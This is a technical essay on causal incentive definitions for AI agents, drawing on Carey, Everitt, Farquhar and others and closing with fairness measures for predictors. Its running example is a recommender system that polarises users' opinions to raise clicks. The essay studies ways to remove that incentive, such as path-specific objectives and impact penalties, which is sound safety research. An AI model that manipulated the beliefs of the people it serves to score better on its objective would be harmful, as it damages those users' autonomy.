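The recommender in the side-effect case polarises every user, which the instrumental control incentive does not capture. Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover this effect. The definition uses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance and a threshold. There is an incentive to impact W if, for every optimal policy π, the distance between W's values under π and π′ exceeds the threshold for some setting of the exogenous variables. With "always show ordinary posts" as the baseline, all three recommenders have an impact incentive on opinions.

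The impact incentive depends on the total effect that a change of policy has on opinions, whether directly or through other variables. Opinions are the outcome here, whereas for the effects in the table they were the mediator and utility was the outcome.

The definition of an impact incentive in Carey's thesis must contain a misprint, because it restricts W to variables that are *not* descendants of the decision. Such a variable has the same value under every policy, so no variable could have an impact incentive under this definition. The theorem that follows has the correct condition: a diagram admits an impact incentive on W exactly when W and some utility node are both descendants of the decision.

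To prove soundness, Carey considers the two ways the condition can fail. If W is not a descendant of the decision, its distance from the baseline is always zero. If no utility node is a descendant of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. To prove completeness, Carey copies the decision along one path to W and along another to utility. The optimal policy then sets W to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 sets it to 0. The criterion includes side effects because the two paths need not meet.

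Whether a variable has an impact incentive can depend on the choice of baseline policy π′. If π′ is optimal, it is an optimal policy at zero distance from the baseline, so no variable has an impact incentive relative to π′. For example, a company that compared its recommender with the click-maximising system it already ran would find no impact incentive.

### Intent

The recommender in the cost case has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, but it would be odd to conclude that it shows polarising posts *in order to* polarise people. Definitions of intent distinguish having such an incentive from intending the outcome. Each compares an optimal policy π* with a worse policy π′ and tests whether influence on a variable explains why π* performs better.

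Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed the version that Carey calls additive intent in 2018. Suppose that π′ came with a guarantee that the variable would take the value it has under π*. If π′ would then do at least as well as π*, the influence was the reason to prefer π*. Carey adds a subtractive version, in which π* loses its influence and the variable takes the value it has under π′. If π* would then do no better than π′, the influence was again the reason. For the recommender, with ordinary posts as the alternative, the conditions on average clicks are:

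additive intent: U(0, O_1) ≥ U_1

subtractive intent: U(1, O_0) ≤ U_0

The means case satisfies both, since 8 ≥ 7 and 4 ≤ 5. The cost case satisfies neither, since 4 < 7 and 8 > 5.

Both conditions concern the direct part. The natural direct effect of moving from 1 to 0 is U(0, O_1) − U_1. Additive intent therefore requires that the agent would lose nothing by changing its posts back while the user's opinions stayed polarised. Subtractive intent requires NDE(0→1) to be zero or negative, meaning that polarising posts would gain nothing if opinions stayed as they were. Intent to influence a single variable therefore requires the indirect part to account for the whole advantage of the chosen policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive only requires it to be nonzero.

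The two versions of intent agree in an additive model but can disagree when there is interaction, because the direct effect then depends on the direction of the change. For example, the two extra clicks might come only if the posts are polarising *and* the user is polarised, or either one might be enough.

| Rule for the extra clicks | Instrumental control incentive | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
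|---|---|---|---|
| Means | yes | yes | yes |
| Side effect | no | no | no |
| Cost | yes | no | no |
| Both needed | yes | no | yes |
| Either enough | no | yes | no |

When either one is enough, the change in opinions makes no difference to a user who is already looking at polarising posts, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But if the user were certain to be polarised anyway, ordinary posts would do just as well, which is enough for additive intent. Carey says that subtractive intent is closer to the instrumental control incentive, and the table supports this. All three notions nonetheless have the same graphical criterion.

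Under the full definition of intent, an agent intends to influence every variable in a smallest set that satisfies the condition. Whether it intends to influence a particular variable therefore depends on how much detail the diagram has. Suppose clicks average 5 + D + O, so that the direct and indirect parts contribute one click each. Opinions alone do not satisfy either condition, so the recommender does not intend to influence them. Now add a variable A for the attention that the posts attract, with A = D and clicks equal to 5 + A + O. Attention and opinions together satisfy both conditions, and neither does alone, so the recommender now intends to influence both, even though the system has not changed. The instrumental control incentive on opinions is present in both diagrams.

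Carey also evaluates intent in a model of the agent's beliefs, whereas incentives concern the world as it is. An agent that wrongly believes that polarised users click more can intend to polarise them without having an instrumental control incentive to do so.

### Why a spurious association leaves no trace

Suppose instead that posts have no effect on opinions. Half of users are polarised before they arrive, the system can observe which ones, and people click most on posts that match their views. The system shows polarising posts to polarised users and ordinary posts to everyone else. The total effect on polarisation is then zero, but the total variation is 1, its maximum, because everyone who sees polarising posts is polarised and no one else is.

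This system has no instrumental control incentive or impact incentive on opinions, and no intent to influence them. Each of these definitions compares two values of a variable, changing only the decision or the policy and keeping the exogenous variables fixed. The decision cannot affect opinions, so O has the same value on both sides of the comparison. Therefore U_{O_d} equals U, the distance from any baseline is zero, and replacing the value of O under one policy with its value under another changes nothing. The association does not appear in these comparisons because it exists only across users, and each comparison is within a single user.

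The same reasoning applies when posts do have some effect. If polarised users are more likely to see polarising posts and the posts polarise them further, the three notions depend only on the further polarisation, not on the rest of the association. The instrumental control incentive has a second safeguard against spurious association, because its definition holds the decision context fixed, which closes every back-door path out of the decision.

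### Rewarding the direct part

Once designers know that influencing opinions helps an agent get clicks, they can try to change the objective so that it no longer does. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method for handling "delicate state", meaning any part of the world for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may not be entitled to rank these beliefs, so they cannot solve the problem with a better reward function, and it is preferable for the agent to have no incentive to influence them.

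A path-specific objective scores each decision by the utility it would produce if the delicate variable took the value it would have had under some default decision. With ordinary posts as the default, the recommender maximises U(d, O_0), the clicks it would get if its posts left opinions alone. Subtracting the constant U_0, which does not affect the choice, gives

E[U(d, O_0)] − E[U_0] = NDE(0→d)

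The new objective is the natural direct effect. Under this objective, no recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. In the means case, polarising posts now score 4 and ordinary posts score 5, so the system switches to ordinary posts. In the side-effect case the scores are 7 and 5, and in the cost case they are 8 and 5, so these two systems keep showing polarising posts and their users still end up polarised.

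Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with an agent whose task is to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent barges. An agent that evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path assigns no value to barging and takes the long path, but it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. The method therefore lets an agent respond to the delicate variable, here the person's position, without giving the agent a reason to change it.

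The default value of the delicate state must not depend on the agent's present action, or the incentive to influence that state returns. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the most principled option is to simulate how the state would develop under a trusted policy. Where designers cannot do that, they can use a rule for how the state tends to develop by itself, or freeze it at its current value.

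The path-specific objective is also hard to measure. In an environment with several time steps, a change in one part of the world may affect the reward both by itself and through the delicate state. Calculating the objective requires the new value of that part for one route and the old value for the other. No experiment can provide both at once, although a simulation can. For recommenders, Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer the hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour under additional assumptions.

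Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown, and those who clicked used the service more. The simulation trained a population of small neural networks and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. The researchers changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, so that it ignored changes in users' preferences. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted, since even random recommendations moved them somewhat. Accurate recommendations moved them faster because an accurate system shows people the same topics repeatedly.

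### Penalising the impact instead

An impact measure would deal with that remaining drift by subtracting a penalty from the agent's utility. The penalty grows with the distance between the delicate variable and a baseline value. In the side-effect case, a penalty of more than 2 clicks for a polarised user makes ordinary posts the better choice, which the path-specific objective could not do.

Carey notes that the penalty makes utility depend on opinions, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the very variable the designers wanted to protect. The agent will now try to keep opinions near the baseline. This is useful if political content creators are radicalising users and the designers want the system to resist this, so an impact measure is the better tool in that case. If the worry is manipulation by the recommender, Carey prefers a path-specific objective, which leaves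 people free to change their minds and discover new interests.

These incentives also depend on the baseline. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes a common baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. An agent with this baseline has no incentive to interfere with events around it or to undo the effects of its own actions. It also ignores delayed effects, and has no incentive to offset an unwanted one it has already set in motion. A recommender with this baseline would not counteract the content creators' influence, since that influence would continue if it did nothing. Carey's defensive recommender needs a baseline that stays fixed as the users change.

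An impact measure also faces the counterfactual problem, because it requires knowing what a user's opinions would have been otherwise. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure, but this loses some information. If half of users lean left, half lean right, and the system converts all of them to the other side, the distribution stays the same and the penalty is zero, even though every user's opinion has changed.

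### The objection from shared information

Armstrong and Gorman objected to counterfactual objectives of this kind in 2021. As Farquhar and colleagues describe the problem, an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable without an incentive to do so, if that variable carries information about utility. For example, the content that a user finds most interesting, given their present views, might also radicalise them, and a system that ignores its effect on opinions would still choose it.

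Shared information also causes trouble when the agent has to *learn* how clicks depend on opinions. Suppose that polarising posts change what users know about a topic as well as what they think about it, and that the two always change together. Let K be 1 if the user has the new knowledge. The data then fit both of these rules equally well:

clicks = 5 − D + 3O

clicks = 5 − D + 3K

To apply the path-specific objective, the system must predict the clicks of a user who has seen polarising posts and acquired the knowledge but kept their old opinions. The data contain no such users. With the rule that uses O, the system predicts 4 clicks and shows ordinary posts. With the rule that uses K, it predicts 7 and keeps showing polarising posts, even if opinions actually drive the clicks and the designers have removed the path through opinions from the objective.

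Everitt and colleagues call this incentive instrumental because controlling the variable is a tool for obtaining utility. The term excludes side effects, and they never claimed that a variable is safe from influence when the incentive is absent. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method gives safe behaviour only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. They add that several earlier proposals relied on stability without acknowledging it.

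Anyone who replies this way concedes the main point. One example can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a system is stable, and their own simulated recommender was unstable. Stability also doesn't help with the learning problem, where the system may keep polarising users because its model is wrong. Holding K fixed as well restores the right choice in this example, but it is hard to know when to stop fixing variables, because a system that ignores every effect that posts have on a user has little basis for preferring one post to another.

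### Where the agent ends

Even when the causal structure is fully known, whether something counts as a means or a side effect can depend on what the modeller calls the agent. Carey borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, a system learns a function q(s, d) that estimates the expected reward for taking decision d in state s, then picks the decision with the highest estimate.

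One can treat the whole system as an agent that chooses D to maximise the reward R. The decision influences the next state of the world, which influences the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. Alternatively, one can define the agent as only the part that looks up the estimates and picks the largest. Its utility is q(s, d), which depends only on the current state and the decision. The decision still influences the next state, but no arrow leads from the next state to the agent's utility. The diagram therefore admits an impact incentive on the next state but no instrumental control incentive.

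Suppose the recommender in the means case learns this way, and estimates 7 clicks for polarising posts and 5 for ordinary ones. With the reward as utility, choosing polarising posts has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of 3. With the estimate as utility, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 0, as in the side-effect case. The system and the posts it shows are the same under both models. The estimate for polarising posts reaches 7 only because polarised users click more, but that fact is now part of the function q, and the diagram does not represent it. Carey warns that harmful influence may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective in such a model, although it is by definition a side effect.

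Whether the diagram uses the reward or the estimate as the utility also affects the remedy. With the reward as utility, a path-specific objective makes the recommender switch to ordinary posts. With the estimate as utility, there is no path through opinions to remove, so the recommender keeps choosing polarising posts. Carey considers whether more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms could determine which variables are really decisions, but leaves the question open. The answer would still depend on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms.

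## Can a purely spurious effect be incentivised?

Instrumental control incentives, impact incentives and intent all exclude associations that the decision does not cause. Such an association could still be present under every optimal policy, which would make it incentivised. The literature does not seem to contain a direct answer to whether this can happen. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It examines when every optimal predictor must treat two groups more differently than the training data do, but its closing discussion does not consider an agent's association with outcomes that it cannot affect. The published definitions are still enough to derive an answer. Results below without a source are derivations of this kind, not published theorems.

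### Confounding that comes from the policy

In most of science, common causes exist regardless of what anyone wants. Plecko and Bareinboim mention the obesity paradox, in which intensive-care patients with more body fat are more likely to survive, although the evidence suggests that the fat isn't the cause. But a common cause can confound an agent's decision only if the policy uses the agent's observations.

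Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and that a forecast is right 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. Carrying an umbrella costs 1, and getting wet without one costs 5. The diagram has two parts:

forecast ← air pressure → rain

forecast → umbrella → comfort ← rain

The forecast is for rain on 34% of days (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). It rains on 79.4% of those days (0.27/0.34) and on 4.5% of the others (0.03/0.66). The table compares three policies.

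| Policy | Rain when carrying | Rain when not carrying | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 79.4% | 4.5% | 0.49 |
| Toss a fair coin | 30% | 30% | 1.25 |
| Defy the forecast | 4.5% | 79.4% | 2.01 |

The umbrella never affects the rain, so the total effect is zero in every row. The total variation is about 0.75, 0 and −0.75, all of it spurious. The weather is the same in every row, so these values differ only because the policy does.

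The coin toss illustrates a general fact. Let ε stand for the values of all the exogenous variables except the decision's own. These determine X_d, the value that an outcome X takes under do(D = d). A policy that ignores every observation chooses D from private randomness alone, which is independent of ε, so

E[X | D = d] = E[X_d | D = d] = E[X_d] = E[X | do(D = d)]

The first step holds because X equals X_d whenever D = d. X therefore has the same average whether we observe D = d or set D to d, so the decision has no spurious effect on any outcome.

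A policy that does use its observations loses this guarantee overall but keeps it within each decision context. Given a context c, the policy has only private randomness left to draw on, while ε determines both c and X_d. Therefore

E[X | D = d, c] = E[X_d | D = d, c] = E[X_d | c] = E[X | do(D = d), c]

This corresponds algebraically to the observations blocking every back-door path. Spurious variation comes from comparing unlike cases, a general point that Plecko and Bareinboim trace to Pearson in the nineteenth century.

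We could not see this in the records of a perfectly optimal person, who always carries the umbrella when the forecast is for rain and never otherwise, because no forecast would have both days with the umbrella and days without it to compare. But suppose the person forgets the umbrella on one in ten of the days with a forecast of rain. On days with that forecast, it rains 79.4% of the time whether or not the person carries the umbrella, although the total variation over all days is still 0.71.

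Both derivations assume that the exogenous variables are independent, so they do not cover cases where a hidden confounder affects both an agent's choice and the outcome.

### When the decision makes no difference to utility

A football fan cares only about whether the team wins. The star striker plays in half of the matches, and the team wins 80% of the matches with him and 40% of those without him. The fan sees the line-up and then decides whether to wear a scarf, which has no effect on the match.

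If the fan wears the scarf exactly when the striker plays, the team wins 80% of the matches when the fan wears it and 40% of the others. The total variation in the fan's utility is 0.4, and all of it is spurious. If the fan instead decides by coin toss, the team still wins 60% of its matches overall, but wearing the scarf is no longer associated with winning. Both policies are optimal, so the fan has no incentive to produce the association.

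The same argument works for any single-decision problem. Write π(d | c) for the probability that the policy chooses d in context c. Expected utility is then

E[U] = Σ_c P(c) Σ_d π(d | c) E[U_d | c]

If the decision has no effect on expected utility in any context, E[U_d | c] is the same for every d, so the formula's value doesn't depend on the policy. Every policy is then optimal, including the coin toss, which has no spurious effect on utility or on anything else. (Always wearing the scarf is optimal too, but then there are no matches without it to compare, so the total variation is undefined.) Carey uses this reasoning for graphs in which no path runs from the decision to utility. With the formula, it also applies to models where a path exists but the decision doesn't affect expected utility in any context.

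The argument applies only when the causal effect is absent. In the umbrella example, average utility is −1 on days with the umbrella and −0.23 on days without it, so the total variation is −0.77. Yet carrying the umbrella every day instead of never would raise average utility by 0.5. The total variation therefore consists of a total effect of 0.5 and a spurious part of −1.27. As the next calculation shows, this spurious part is present under every optimal policy, but it comes with a causal part.

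### Association as a by-product

The only optimal policy is to carry the umbrella exactly when the forecast is rain. After a forecast of rain, the expected loss is 5 × 0.794 = 3.97 without the umbrella and 1 with it. After a dry forecast, it is 0.23 without the umbrella and still 1 with it. The association of 0.75 between umbrella and rain is therefore incentivised. It is also purely spurious on any definition, since the umbrella has no effect on rain in any context.

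If Mr Jones waters his lawn when the forecast is dry, he produces an association in the other direction, because watering then predicts dry weather without causing it.

These by-products would be the same if the person acted differently, since giving up an umbrella doesn't change the weather. They therefore differ from side effects such as the dirty gym clothes that Everitt and colleagues mention in their 2019 paper, which are caused by exercising.

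By-products of this kind are common. If one decision is among the best in every context, always making it is optimal, and a constant decision is not associated with anything. If there is no such decision, the decision statistically depends on the observations under every optimal policy, even though it cannot influence them. If it were independent of them, some decision would have the same positive probability in every context, including one where it is not among the best. An agent therefore has an incentive to produce a purely spurious association with its observations, taken together, exactly when seeing them raises the best expected utility it can achieve.

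The words "taken together" are necessary. Suppose an agent sees two fair coins and wins by correctly saying whether they match. Its decision depends on the pair but is independent of either coin alone, so the spurious association is with whether the coins match.

The size of the association is a poor guide to how much the agent gains from the policy that produces it. Suppose that carrying the umbrella costs 0.23 instead of 1. Following the forecast is still the only optimal policy, and the association with rain is still 0.75, but always carrying the umbrella would cost only 0.002 more per day than following the forecast. If the cost of carrying falls below 5/22, or about 0.227, always carrying becomes the only optimal policy and the association disappears. At exactly 5/22 the two policies tie, so one optimal policy lacks the association and there is no incentive.

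### Which variables can be involved

The umbrella is associated with rain because the forecast is. It is also associated with air pressure and anything else that depends on the weather, such as ice-cream sales. A graph can rule out associations with other variables.

Let X be a variable that the decision does not influence. A spurious association with X can be incentivised only if X is d-connected to some requisite observation, which may be X itself. Two variables are d-connected here if an open path joins them when no variables are conditioned on. The proof uses the lemma from Everitt et al. (2021) that some optimal policy depends only on requisite observations.

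**Proof.** Suppose that no requisite observation is d-connected to X. Then X is independent of all the requisite observations jointly. Take an optimal policy that depends only on them. Under this policy, the decision is a function of the requisite observations and private randomness, which together are independent of X. Hence

E[X | D = d] = E[X]

for every decision d that the policy ever makes. At least one optimal policy therefore has no association with X, so the association is not incentivised.

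Ashurst and colleagues use the same proof pattern for a predictor and a sensitive attribute such as gender. Their proof uses the average prediction for people with a given attribute, whereas this one uses the average outcome for a given decision.

An example in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows two ways the condition can fail. A lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. Attendance affects the test results and depends partly on how many graduate students are in the class and whether students fall ill. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students and what reviewers said about a recent paper, but cannot know about illness in advance.

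- **Graduate students:** The number of graduate students is a requisite observation, so the graph allows an incentivised association between it and online lectures.
- **Paper reviews:** The lecturer observes the reviews, but they are nonrequisite. Some optimal policy ignores them.
- **Illness:** Information about illness would be useful, but the lecturer has none. The path from illness to the number of graduate students runs through attendance, which is a collider, so the path is closed.

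Carey and colleagues point out that the lecturer has no control incentive on any of the three, because no path leads from the decision to them. (Their control incentive is the forerunner of the instrumental control incentive.) The number of graduate students differs from the other two in whether it meets the condition for spurious association.

It also differs from the criterion for a response incentive, which exists on a variable if, under every optimal policy, intervening on that variable would change the decision. That requires a directed path from the variable to a requisite observation. Air pressure has such a path through the forecast. Rain does not, so if someone seeded the clouds after the forecast came out, the person would make the same choice about the umbrella. There is therefore no response incentive on rain, even though the association with rain is incentivised.

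As with other graphical criteria, meeting the condition does not guarantee an incentive. If the forecast were right only 60% of the time, rain would follow 22% of the dry forecasts. Even after a dry forecast, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home would be 1.11, so always carrying it would be best. The umbrella would then give no information about rain, although the graph would be the same and the forecast would still be informative.

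Failing the condition also offers only limited protection, because other optimal policies may still have the association and, as Ashurst and colleagues note, trained models may be far from optimal. The lecturer could still put lectures online after bad reviews out of habit, if the choice made little difference.

For a variable that the decision does influence, one first deletes the arrows out of the decision and then looks for an open path. The proof is the same with X_d in place of X. In the umbrella example, the path

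forecast ← air pressure → rain → comfort

survives the deletion. This is why the person's comfort can have a spurious association with the umbrella on top of the causal one.

### Where the gain comes from

Without the forecast, the person's best policy is to carry the umbrella every day at a cost of 1. The forecast lowers the expected cost to 0.49, so it is worth 0.51 a day. None of this gain comes from influencing the rain, and the person has no instrumental control incentive on it.

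The association with rain is useful to the person. Suppose that rain were just as frequent but fell independently of the umbrella. The person would still carry the umbrella on 34% of days, and would get wet on 30% of the other 66%. The cost would be 0.34 + 5 × 0.3 × 0.66 = 1.33 instead of 0.49. Making ice-cream sales independent of the umbrella would not change the cost. Both associations are purely spurious and incentivised, but only the one with rain affects the person's utility.

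A short calculation shows why. For a decision with two values, let b(c) be the expected benefit of choosing 1 instead of 0 in context c, and let p(c) be the probability that the policy chooses 1 there. Then E[U] = E[U_0] + E[p(c) b(c)]. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average of b(c) is the total effect on utility, so

E[U] = E[U_0] + P(D = 1) × TE + Cov(p(c), b(c))

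The benefit of the umbrella is 2.97 after a forecast of rain and −0.77 after a forecast of dry weather. The three terms are −1.5, 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17 and 0.84, and they add up to −0.49. A person who carried the umbrella on a random 34% of days would get only the first two terms.

The covariance is between the decision and its causal benefit. Rain matters because an umbrella does more good in the rain. If rain spoiled the day equally with or without an umbrella, b(c) would be the same in every context and the covariance would be zero, however closely umbrella use tracked the weather. The agent gains from a spurious association with a variable only when the decision has a causal effect on utility and that effect varies with the variable.

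This incentive is for matching rather than influence, so it gives a designer no reason to worry that the agent will tamper with the weather. It is a problem, though, if the designer wants to keep the forecast secret, because anybody who sees the umbrella can infer the forecast.

### When positive and negative effects cancel

So far, the decision has either had no effect on the outcome in any context or had an effect that showed up in the average. The answer about utility is the opposite when the decision affects the outcome in some contexts but has no effect on average.

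Let W be 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The agent sees W and then chooses D. Its utility is 2 if D = W = 1, 1 if D = W = 0, and 0 if D and W differ. The only optimal policy is to set D = W.

Setting D to 1 in every case yields 2 one-third of the time, for an average of 2/3. Setting D to 0 in every case yields 1 two-thirds of the time, which is also 2/3. The total effect on utility is therefore zero. Under the optimal policy, however, the agent gets 2 whenever D = 1 and 1 whenever D = 0, so the total variation is 1. Plecko and Bareinboim's formula assigns all of it to the spurious part:

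Exp-SE(1) − Exp-SE(0) = (2 − 2/3) − (1 − 2/3) = 1

By the average measure, this effect on utility is purely spurious, and it is present under the only optimal policy. Yet the decision affects utility whichever value W takes. Choosing 1 instead of 0 gains 2 when W = 1 and loses 1 when W = 0. These effects cancel on average because W = 0 is twice as likely as W = 1. By matching W, the agent gets an average utility of 4/3, twice the most it could get by ignoring W. The improvement of 2/3 is entirely the covariance term.

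Plecko and Bareinboim say that their formula clearly separates causal from spurious variation. It does separate the *average* causal effect from the rest, but the rest can include the consequences of causal effects that cancel. Averaging over a different group gives a different division, as in the earlier coin example:

| Causal effect averaged over | Causal part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with D = 1 | 2 | −1 |
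| All cases | 0 | 1 |
| Cases with D = 0 | −1 | 2 |

Only the middle row makes the association look purely spurious.

The example still matters when the probability that W is 1 isn't exactly 1/3. If that probability is q, the total effect is 3q − 1, which can be anywhere between −1 and 2. The optimal policy, the total variation and the decision's effect on utility in each context are the same for every q strictly between 0 and 1. At q = 0.3, for example, the total effect is −0.1 and the spurious part is 1.1.

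Carey's coin-guessing game is even simpler and removes the association altogether. A player who sees the coin always guesses correctly and gets 1. The total effect of saying "heads" is zero because the coin is fair, and the total variation is zero because the player never loses. But in each context, the choice determines whether the player wins.

"Purely spurious" could thus mean two things. It could mean that the decision has no effect on the outcome's expected value *in any context*. A purely spurious effect on utility in this sense is never incentivised, because every policy is then optimal. Or it could mean that the effect is zero *on average over all contexts*. In this sense, a purely spurious effect on utility can be incentivised, as it is when the agent matches W. The umbrella has no effect on rain under either definition, and its association with rain is still incentivised.

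The contextual definition is better for incentives because an agent chooses after seeing the context. The average effect instead measures what would happen if someone imposed the same decision in every case. Carey and colleagues already define control incentives by context, and by their definition the agent that matches W has a control incentive on its own utility. When W = 1, giving utility the value it would have had under D = 0 reduces it from 2 to 0.

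### Predictors and correlation

Prediction seems to be a counterexample to the claim that an agent profits from association only through a causal effect. A weather forecaster does not influence the weather, and the whole job is to make forecasts correlate with it. Ashurst and colleagues model a predictor as a decision whose utility depends on the prediction and the true label, for instance through the squared error. The expected squared error of a prediction P for a label Y is

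E[(Y − P)²] = Var(Y) + Var(P) + (E[Y] − E[P])² − 2 Cov(Y, P)

The covariance appears here, and for given averages and variances, a higher covariance means a smaller error. The objection is right that the predictor gains from a purely spurious association, and that this association is more than a by-product, unlike the one between umbrellas and ice-cream sales.

But a predictor's score depends on how close each prediction is to its label, and correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for that. If a forecaster predicts exactly 10 millimetres too much rain every day, the forecasts correlate perfectly with the rainfall but have a mean squared error of 100. In a desert where it never rains, a forecaster who always predicts zero makes no errors, but the forecasts don't correlate with the rainfall.

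The prediction also has a causal effect on the score. Suppose a forecaster gets 1 point for correctly predicting whether it will rain and 0 otherwise, and has an instrument as accurate as the forecast in the umbrella example. After a rain reading, predicting rain instead of dry weather adds 0.59 to the expected score. After a dry reading, it subtracts 0.91. Following the instrument is the best policy and scores 0.9 on average, while always predicting dry weather scores 0.7. The forecaster gains in the same way as the person with the umbrella. If the judges ignored the predictions and awarded points at random, the forecasts could still correlate with the weather, but the forecaster would have no incentive to make them do so.

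A contest could reward correlation more directly by ranking forecasters on the correlation coefficient over a year. Adding 10 millimetres to every prediction would then not change the score. If the forecasters hand in all their predictions at once, the year is a single decision problem in which the decision is the whole list and the utility is the coefficient. The list still affects the score, as it must for the forecaster to have a reason to match the weather. This reasoning assumes that the agent maximises an expected utility over all cases, which excludes measures that average results only over the cases where the agent chose to act.

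## When a decision varies with a sensitive attribute

So far, the decision has been the cause. In fairness research, where the causal explanation formula comes from, the cause is a sensitive attribute of a person, such as gender or race, and the outcome is a decision about that person. The total variation is then the difference between two groups' average decisions. Researchers have published results on incentives when the decision is the outcome, covering both statistical and causal measures.

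### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

A response incentive on a variable X means that every optimal policy responds to X, as with air pressure in the umbrella example. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision for at least one setting of the exogenous variables.

A diagram admits the incentive exactly when X is a requisite observation or has a directed path to one. If neither holds, an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations does not respond to X. To show that this criterion is complete, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the path carries information the agent needs.

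Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school → predicted grade → accuracy

gender → predicted grade

The model observes each applicant's high school and gender. In this imaginary cohort, gender has no effect on grades, so it is nonrequisite. The high school is requisite, and race influences it. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

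Response incentives correspond to counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a person's attribute would leave the probability of each decision as it was:

P(D_a′ = d | context, a) = P(D = d | context, a)

for every decision d, every context and every pair of values a and a′. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually *unfair* with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on it.

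The theorem concerns all optimal policies together, whereas a single policy can respond to a sensitive attribute and still be counterfactually fair. Suppose the university tossed a coin for each applicant, admitting women on heads and men on tails. This policy responds to gender, because changing an applicant's gender with the same coin toss would change the decision. But it is counterfactually fair, because everyone has an even chance of admission whatever their gender. This mismatch doesn't arise for incentives, because admitting all applicants on heads would be just as good, and that policy doesn't respond to gender.

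Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Race and gender are both ancestors, so this test flags both. The response incentive criterion flags only race as a concern in an optimal predictor.

The university could remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the model. Gender would then be the model's only input, and because gender doesn't help predict grades, the model would minimize squared error by predicting the same grade for everyone. Race, which has no value of information while the high school is an input, may have some once it is hidden. A new input that happened to correlate with race could then leak information that improves the model's predictions.

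### A common cause is enough

A decision can vary with an attribute under every optimal policy even though there is no response incentive on it. Suppose that half of a university's applicants come from the north of a country and half from the south. In the north 80% of them are Catholic, and in the south 20%. Northern schools are better, so northerners average a grade of 70 and southerners 60. Religion has no effect on grades. The diagram contains

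religion ← region → school → grade

and the model sees only the school. Under squared error, the only optimal policy is to predict 70 for pupils of northern schools and 60 for the others. Catholics then receive an average prediction of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68, and everyone else 62.

The total variation of 6 is entirely spurious because no directed path leads from religion to the prediction. An applicant who converted would get the same prediction, so the policy is counterfactually fair. Checking a predictor only for response incentives will miss this kind of disparity.

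### Disparities that the labels do not contain

In the example, the gap of 6 matches the gap in real grades. Ashurst and colleagues ask when an optimal predictor must have a larger gap than the labels, which are the true outcomes in its training data. With Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the attribute, the *introduced total variation* is

ITV = |E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0]| − |E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]|

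The paper's first example is a model that uses applicants' degrees to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Of the men, 80% have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, and the figures are reversed for women. The pass rate is 51% for maths graduates and 49% for statistics graduates. As a result, 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Under this loss, the best policy predicts that all mathematicians pass and all statisticians fail. The model then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6. The actual pass rates differ by 0.012, so the introduced total variation is 0.588. Under squared error, the best predictions are 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. The average predictions for men and women then also differ by 0.012, so the introduced total variation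 is 0.

The larger gap improves the model's accuracy very little. If there are as many women as men, predicting that everyone passes would be right 50% of the time, and predicting from the degree is right 51%.

The definition compares magnitudes, so it does not capture a reversal in direction. If women did better than men by some amount and a model predicted that men would do better by the same amount, the introduced total variation would be zero.

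Two older fairness criteria differ in whether they rule out introduced total variation. *Separation* requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute among people with the same label. It rules out introduced total variation if labels are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between them. The gap in predictions then equals the gap in labels multiplied by the difference between the average predictions for the two labels, and that difference is at most 1. *Sufficiency* requires the label to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction, and it does not rule out introduced total variation. The hiring model satisfies sufficiency under both losses, because the degree can be inferred from the prediction, and gender gives no further information about the test once the degree is known.

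In an appendix, Ashurst and colleagues replace the gap in averages with mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

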